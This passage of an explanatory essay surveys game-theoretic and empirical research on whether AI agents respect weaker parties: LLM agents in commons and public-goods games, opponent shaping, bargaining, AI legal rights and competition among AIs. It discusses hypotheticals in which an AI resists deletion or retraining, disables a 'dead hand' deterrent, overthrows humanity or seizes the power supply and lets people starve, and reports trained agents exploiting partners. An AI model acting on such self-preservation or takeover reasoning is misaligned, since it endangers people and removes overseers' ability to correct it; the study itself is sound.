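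Downes and colleagues also ran a pilot in which 540 agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick or Amazon Nova Pro, drew supplies from a stock that the prompt described as shared. In one condition, an agent had to draw an average of 13.75 units per period to stay solvent. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents in this condition drew only 13.4 on average and went bankrupt. They may have believed that they were leaving more for the others, but their restraint helped nobody because the program granted every request in full. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot contained no real dilemma, so it can't show how these models behave in one.

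Better reasoning could change such results in either direction. Downes and colleagues expect it to move models towards whatever the stated payoffs reward, and they cite work in which reasoning models became free riders in public-goods games. Some of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested are newer than O'Neill's, but the five include light versions built for cheap, large-scale use. Perrault and Wilder tested a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.1, which valued another model's credits as highly as its own, but their test involved dividing rewards rather than bargaining with a rival.

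### Altruism that misses what others need

An agent can try to help others and still fail if it misunderstands what they need. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had groups of language models fish from a shared lake. Each agent ate a fixed amount of food each round and starved if its savings ran out. Nobody told the agents how their catches would affect the lake, so they had to learn this as they went. They could punish one another, learn from successful neighbours and vote on a rule for the group.

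The agents began with either altruistic principles, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or selfish ones, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. The researchers ran each condition ten times for up to 50 rounds, stopping early if the fish stock collapsed or an agent starved. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since overtaken them.

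When fish bred slowly, groups of the larger models survived longer if they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early whatever their principles. When fish bred quickly, the smaller models often survived longer if they started out selfish, because some altruistic groups protected the fish stock at the expense of one another's need to eat and caught so little that they starved while the lake was still well stocked.

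In the rich lake, the choice of model explained about 28 per cent of the variation in survival, and the starting principles explained 2 per cent. Agreeing on a rule could matter more than starting with good intentions. In tests that removed some of the mechanisms, groups that could vote on a rule but not learn from their neighbours lasted 27 rounds on average, and the initially selfish ones among them lasted 38. Groups that could neither vote nor learn from their neighbours lasted 16.

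Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found a similar excess of goodwill in much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write collective or selfish strategies for three games, then to turn these into code. They combined the resulting 9,216 programs in groups of 4 to 256, with 200 random draws for each mixture.

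One game required at least half the group to cooperate in each round. If enough did, everybody received 2, and anyone who had not cooperated kept an extra 1. With four players, the group receives a total of 10 if two cooperate, but only 8 if all four do. The collective strategies often cooperated even when the group already had enough cooperators. Groups did best when only about half of their members had collective instructions.

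Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of anyone who earned more. They repeated the simulation 100 times for each game and group size. In the table, welfare ranges from 0, the group's worst possible total, to 100, its best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
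| **Funding a public good** | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| **Avoiding a shared risk** | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| **Using a shared resource** | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups, and everyone ended up worse off. Group size matters because each contribution of 1 to the public good is doubled and then split equally among all members. In a group of four, a contributor gets back 0.5, so contributing makes sense for an agent that values the others' payoffs more than one third as much as its own. In a group of 64, a contributor gets back only 0.03, and the necessary weight rises to almost one half. Small groups also gave cooperators a better chance of meeting only other cooperators and outperforming everyone else.

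These agents could not talk, recognise one another or change their programs during a game, so they could not make deals or build reputations. The models also wrote their strategies with little reasoning, to save money. The results show the danger of relying on goodwill alone in large anonymous groups, but not what the same models could achieve with enforceable agreements.

### Teaching a partner to give in

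Language models that keep learning from their interactions are susceptible to opponent shaping, as other learning agents are. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* tests this with pairs of Gemma 2 2B, a very small model already surpassed by larger ones. One copy learned after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, learned only after watching its partner update several times, so it could discover how its own moves changed its partner over time. Most experiments used five training runs, followed by 100 test games for each trained pair.

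| Game | Without a shaper, each agent gets | With a shaper, the shaper gets | With a shaper, its partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper cooperated often at first, then cut back in stages while its partner kept cooperating. The partner's payoff ended up much lower than the 1 it could have secured by always defecting. In the Stag Hunt, the same method helped both agents, because the shaper could get the highest payoff only if its partner got it too. The shaper gave no weight to its partner's payoff in either game, so whether its influence helped or hurt the partner depended on the game's payoffs.

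The researchers also changed the shaper's payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma so that mutual cooperation was worth the most to it, and left its other payoffs unchanged. All the pairs then learned to cooperate. Under the game's original payoffs, the shaper's score would be nearly 3. An agent scored 1 when neither was a shaper, and a shaper scored 3.96 when it exploited its partner.

The researchers considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both agents' payoffs, which amounts to full respect for its partner. In equilibrium, the shaper then cooperates while its partner defects. Because the shaper values its partner's payoff in every outcome, it has no reason to withhold cooperation, so it cannot teach the partner that defecting leads to a lower payoff. The shaper still has a reason to withhold cooperation if it gets the extra reward only when both cooperate.

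## Whether respect pays when power is unequal

In most of the games so far, an agent gained by respecting others because they responded in ways that helped it. A partner worked harder, a rival held back from striking, or a neighbour returned a favour. An agent that nobody can help or hurt gains nothing from such responses, so whatever it gives up for others is a loss by its original objective. This is the most serious objection to respect as a strategy, because the agents that most need a powerful neighbour's respect usually have the least to offer in return.

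Miller and colleagues accept the objection for an AI far more powerful than everyone around it, because such an AI has no reason to change its objective. An AI that faces a few agents strong enough to matter will probably change its objective somewhat so that they treat it better. An AI competing with many equals, where falling slightly behind is fatal, may have to give up almost everything it originally wanted.

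### How a weak party's share disappears

Suppose a strong agent and a weak one must divide resources worth 100. If they fail to agree, the strong agent takes everything, but the weak one destroys resources worth D in the struggle. An agreement avoids that loss, and the weak agent also does work worth H to the strong one. The disagreement point is therefore 100 − D for the strong agent and 0 for the weak one, and with an agreement they have 100 + H to divide. Nash's rule splits the gain evenly, which gives the weak agent

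(D + H) / 2.

The table shows what happens when the weak agent has no useful work to offer (H = 0). In the last column, the weak agent needs at least 3 to survive, and anything less is worthless to it.

| Damage the weak agent can do (D) | Its share | Its share if it needs at least 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **40** | 20 | 20 |
| **10** | 5 | 5 |
| **4** | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 0.5 | no deal |
| **0** | 0 | no deal |

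The weak agent can lose everything well before its power reaches zero. If it can do 1 unit of damage, the strong agent will give up at most 1 unit to avoid a fight, which is less than the weak agent needs to survive.

A weak party could try to keep D high. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) mention a "dead hand" system that would destroy resources an AI wants if the AI overthrew humanity. The threat is fairly credible, since people who had lost everything would lose little more by carrying it out. But the AI might disable the system first, and an accident could set it off.

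Real concern for the weak agent could protect it where bargaining fails. If the strong agent valued the weak one's survival at more than 3, it would hand over the 3 even when D and H were both zero. The amount may be trivial for a powerful agent. Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* describes an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collects by about 0.000000045 per cent. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but his wealth alone gives him no reason to pay.

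### Trade with the weak

A party that is no longer dangerous may still be useful to a stronger one. Two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, a principle known as comparative advantage. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 in fees. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300, so the lawyer hires the accountant. An AI better than people at every task might likewise pay them to maintain its servers while it used its computing power for something more valuable.

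Yudkowsky objects that the principle of comparative advantage takes both parties' continued existence for granted. It did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived, because keeping them alive was not always profitable. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses the same example. Comparative advantage also gave European settlers no selfish reason to leave Native Americans their land, since the land could be worth more to the settlers than anything its owners would produce on it.

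Suppose a human worker saves an AI computing time worth 8 a day and lives on land and energy that the AI could use to produce 5 a day. The AI is better off keeping the worker. If it later finds a use for the land and energy worth 12 a day, it is better off taking them, even if the worker's comparative advantage has not changed. The AI also has no reason to leave the worker more than the work requires, unless the worker can refuse to work.

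Salib and Goldstein agree that comparative advantage can fail, depending on what the AI is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of chips or electricity. If chips are scarce, the AI gains by hiring people, who do not need chips to live. If electricity is scarce, people use up what the AI needs most, and it does better to seize the power supply and let them starve. They argue that trade under a chip shortage could continue however intelligent the AI became. But a chip shortage is hard to separate from an electricity shortage, because an AI that is short of chips will want to make more, which takes energy and land.

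People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often remark that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't because we can't communicate with them, even though they could do useful work such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects or leaving our houses. She roughly estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 worth of sugar a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. We can't force ants to do this work, and we can't tell them what we want or what we would give them in return, whereas an AI could tell us.

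Grace's point removes one reason to expect no trade, but she grants that AI systems may eventually do everything people can. We would then be less useful to them than ants could be to us. She adds that even an unskilled creature can save a stronger one some trouble by moving out of its way. In the bargaining example, moving is worth only as much to the stronger agent as the trouble of removing the creature by force, and that trouble shrinks as the agent's power grows. The deal may also require the creature to give up its home.

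### Legal rights and repeated trade

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, limit their main argument to moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but could not count on it. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI has goals of its own, it has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AIs each choose to attack or ignore the other. Each gets 3,000 if both ignore and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack.

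Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. In one version of the model, an AI with this right gets a payoff of 1,500 from obeying owners who exploit it and 1,000 from fighting them, so it obeys. If obeying gave it less than 1,000, it would fight. People also could not credibly promise to honour the right as AIs became more capable, because it benefits AIs but leaves people worse off.

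Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which companies already have. A treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to overthrow each other would be unenforceable, because no court would be left to hear the case after a breach. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI supplies a vaccine in return for computing time. If each side gains 3 from every exchange, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. Each side can therefore agree to respect the other's objective without caring about the other, because it gains more from continued trade than from destroying the other.

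That total leaves out discounting, which counts later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange counts δ times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, an agent does better to keep the peace than to attack only if it discounts the future by less than about 20 per cent a year. With one a month, the limit is about 0.7 per cent.

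Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium, which makes the new game a Stag Hunt. If peaceful trade is worth just over 5,000, a player must be about 99.9 per cent sure that the other will trade for trading to be worth the risk. If trade is worth 10,000, the player needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Salib and Goldstein suggest that passing the law would itself help by signalling that people intend to cooperate.

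They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But a very advanced AI might need people less than these groups needed each other. Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably may need nothing from it, and that legal rights will do little good once human comparative advantage runs out. They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves or to copy themselves without oversight, partly because a sudden shift in power could undo the incentives for peace.

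### What other powerful agents may think

A strong agent that needs nothing from its victim may still need the cooperation of others who see the mistreatment. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners who had lent money to a merchant could not recover it once he was in prison, so they became reluctant to do business with any Portuguese merchant, which damaged the country's trade.

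The damage did not save the merchants. The Inquisition used the money it seized to find more victims, and the king could do little to stop it. Others bore most of the loss of trade. The foreigners had withdrawn to protect their own loans, not out of concern for the prisoners. Reputation protects the weak only if the agent mistreating them bears the loss and onlookers have their own reasons to care.

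An AI with powerful peers might give them such a reason. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI that quickly came to dominate the solar system could expect to meet its equals elsewhere one day, and might treat life on Earth well because this would give them evidence about its objective. But sparing Earth a little sunlight would prove hardly anything, since even a ruthless AI could easily give that up for show. Destroying Earth might be more revealing, because it would show that the AI would not give up even a tiny fraction of its resources for others. And peers who don't care about weak creatures may not hold Earth's destruction against the AI, especially if it has always treated agents of their own strength well.

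### The possibility of a stronger agent

Another argument for sparing the weak is that even a dominant agent may one day be the weaker party. Suppose each civilisation in a series meets a weaker one and is later found by a stronger one. If it takes what it wants from the weaker one, it gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If it shares, both get 2. Suppose also that stronger civilisations share with those that shared with the weak and take from those that took.

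Let q be a civilisation's estimate of the chance that it will later meet a stronger one that follows the rule. Sharing brings it 2 now and an average of 2q later, while taking brings it 3 now and nothing later. Sharing therefore does at least as well as taking if q is at least one half. If the later meeting is so distant that its benefit counts only half as much, q must be 1.

The case for respect is much stronger when sparing the weak requires only a tiny sacrifice. Suppose an AI would give up 0.000000045 per cent of its income by leaving Earth its sunlight, and could lose all of that income to a stronger agent. The sacrifice would be worthwhile if the AI put the chance of meeting a rule-following stronger agent at just one in two billion or so. But chances this small are a poor basis for a decision, because the AI can just as easily imagine a stronger agent that rewards growing as fast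 as possible or despises wasting sunlight.

The rule must also be stable among the civilisations themselves. If all of them always take, none gains by being the only one to share, so universal selfishness is an equilibrium too. An agent that knows it is the strongest has nobody to fear and can ignore the rule. The second-strongest, if it knows this, can expect no reward for kindness, so it has no reason to follow the rule either, and so on down to the weakest. The rule therefore works only if agents remain uncertain about who is strongest. A stronger agent must also be able to find out how a weaker one behaved long before they met, and the two must agree on which creatures count. An AI could count only other AIs, sharing generously with them while treating people as we treat ants.

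### Competition that consumes the original objective

An agent surrounded by equals has many reasons to care how others treat it, perhaps too many. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a city on the verge of famine. A wizard offers to free 70 per cent of its people from the need to eat, choosing those who mutilate themselves the most. Everyone else will starve, so people keep injuring themselves slightly more than others have, until nearly everyone has either accepted death or injured themselves almost to the point of death.

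They argue that AIs could do the same to their objectives. Suppose each AI meets a random partner every day, and the two cooperate only if their utility functions show that they will. An AI devotes a share p of its utility function to winning such cooperation, for instance by being strongly averse to betraying allies, and the rest to what it originally wanted. A higher p brings more resources. If an AI with slightly fewer resources than its neighbours dies, only those that keep raising p will survive, until p approaches 1.

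Competition may leave all AIs with nearly the same utility function if a single one is best for survival. This requires that many AIs compete for scarce resources they need to survive, that falling slightly behind is fatal, that all have the same technology, and that they do not coordinate to limit the competition. Miller and colleagues stress that this convergence might not happen. Different places might favour different objectives, or a stable population might contain both aggressive and passive AIs, since aggression succeeds against passive agents but is ruinous when two aggressive agents meet.

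The assumption that the AIs don't coordinate is the most doubtful. They would all be better off with a limit on p, and the limit would be easier to enforce than most agreements, because an AI gains from a higher p only if others can see it. Suppose each AI has 1 unit of resources a day and the agreed limit is 0.2, which leaves 0.8 for its original objective. An AI that slightly exceeds the limit attracts enough partners to double its resources, so it has about 1.6 for its original objective. If the others find out, the agreement collapses, and from then on no AI has anything left for its original objective. If cheating is always discovered the same day, an AI that values tomorrow at least half as much as today gains nothing by cheating.

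Miller and colleagues point out that an AI could break the limit in a way that only one neighbour can see. If the others have a 10 per cent chance of discovering this each day, keeping to the limit is the better choice for an AI only if it values tomorrow at least 91 per cent as much as today. An AI that keeps to the limit also risks death if its neighbours secretly don't, so fear could destroy the agreement even if none of them were greedy.

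The argument is also in tension with itself, because a high p makes an AI a more reliable partner, and reliable partners should find it easier to keep an agreement to limit p. Miller and colleagues similarly acknowledge that AIs with converging objectives might cooperate better, which would undermine the condition that the AIs don't coordinate. Extreme competition could therefore stop well before it eliminates every original objective, though this isn't guaranteed.

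Coordination among powerful agents would not necessarily help weak ones, because an agreement protects the objectives of the agents who make it, and weak agents may not be among them. *On Eating the Sun* contrasts agents that compete for resources with a coordinated regime that acts like a single agent. According to the post, such a regime would be more careful about decisions that are hard to reverse, but it would probably still use up the Sun, since it could later turn the resulting machines into other machines.

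### Superintelligence built for a fixed world

An agent can also fail to respect others because its designers trained it as if others never reacted. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI development takes this approach, which they call solipsistic. Developers train a system on data that do not change in response to it, then score it on tests that do not adapt to it either. Trivedi and colleagues predict that this approach will not produce a cooperative superintelligence, however capable the system becomes.

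In their opening example, three competing reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices rise to match the apparent demand. Soon fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, even though each system has done exactly what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining. They split the effect of a change in the system's policy into a direct effect, which is what the change would achieve if nobody reacted, and an indirect effect, which comes through everyone's reactions. Suppose a phantom booking gains a system 3 points when restaurants don't react, and their reaction takes away 4. Each phantom booking then raises the system's test score by 3 points but leaves it 1 point worse off in the real world. A more capable system exploits such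 patterns harder and so provokes stronger reactions.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a highly intelligent system could not rely on predicting how others will react, because its arrival creates situations with no precedent in its data, others will change their behaviour once they know it is predicting them, and there are too many possible combinations of responses to model. Even perfect predictions would not make its decisions legitimate, and people resist or abandon arrangements they consider illegitimate.

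These arguments apply to an agent whose neighbours can push back. The proof that optimisation undermines itself assumes that other agents' reactions hurt the system. If restaurants could take back only 2 of the 3 that the system gains from a phantom booking, it would still benefit from making phantom bookings. And if other agents' reactions do get in its way, a powerful system can prevent them instead of accommodating them. Some of the assistants that Yang and colleagues trained did this on a small scale, by freezing the bystander. A lack of legitimacy also matters to a system only if people can resist it.

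Trivedi and colleagues propose three changes to AI research. Developers should test systems among people and programs that adapt to them. They should design institutions, such as reputation systems and rules for bidding, alongside the AIs that will use them. And they should preserve people's ability to make their own decisions.

Adaptive partners alone would not be enough, because an agent can learn to exploit their adaptability, as the language models trained to shape their partners did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Institutions could reduce the gains from such exploitation, for example by warning future partners. Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition alone would not produce such safeguards. Selection favours cooperation when agents meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish cheats, but companies can undermine these conditions by retraining an AI or hiding who is responsible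 for it.

Preserving human abilities bears most directly on unequal power. Trivedi and colleagues describe radiologists who come to rely on an AI's diagnoses and gradually lose the skill to catch its mistakes. They also cite a study in which habitual users of satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps than people who found their own way. In the bargaining example, such losses reduce H because people have less to offer an AI that can already do the work. They also reduce D if people can no longer manage without the AI, since obstructing it would then do them too much harm. People could therefore lose much of their bargaining power even if the AI never tried to take it.
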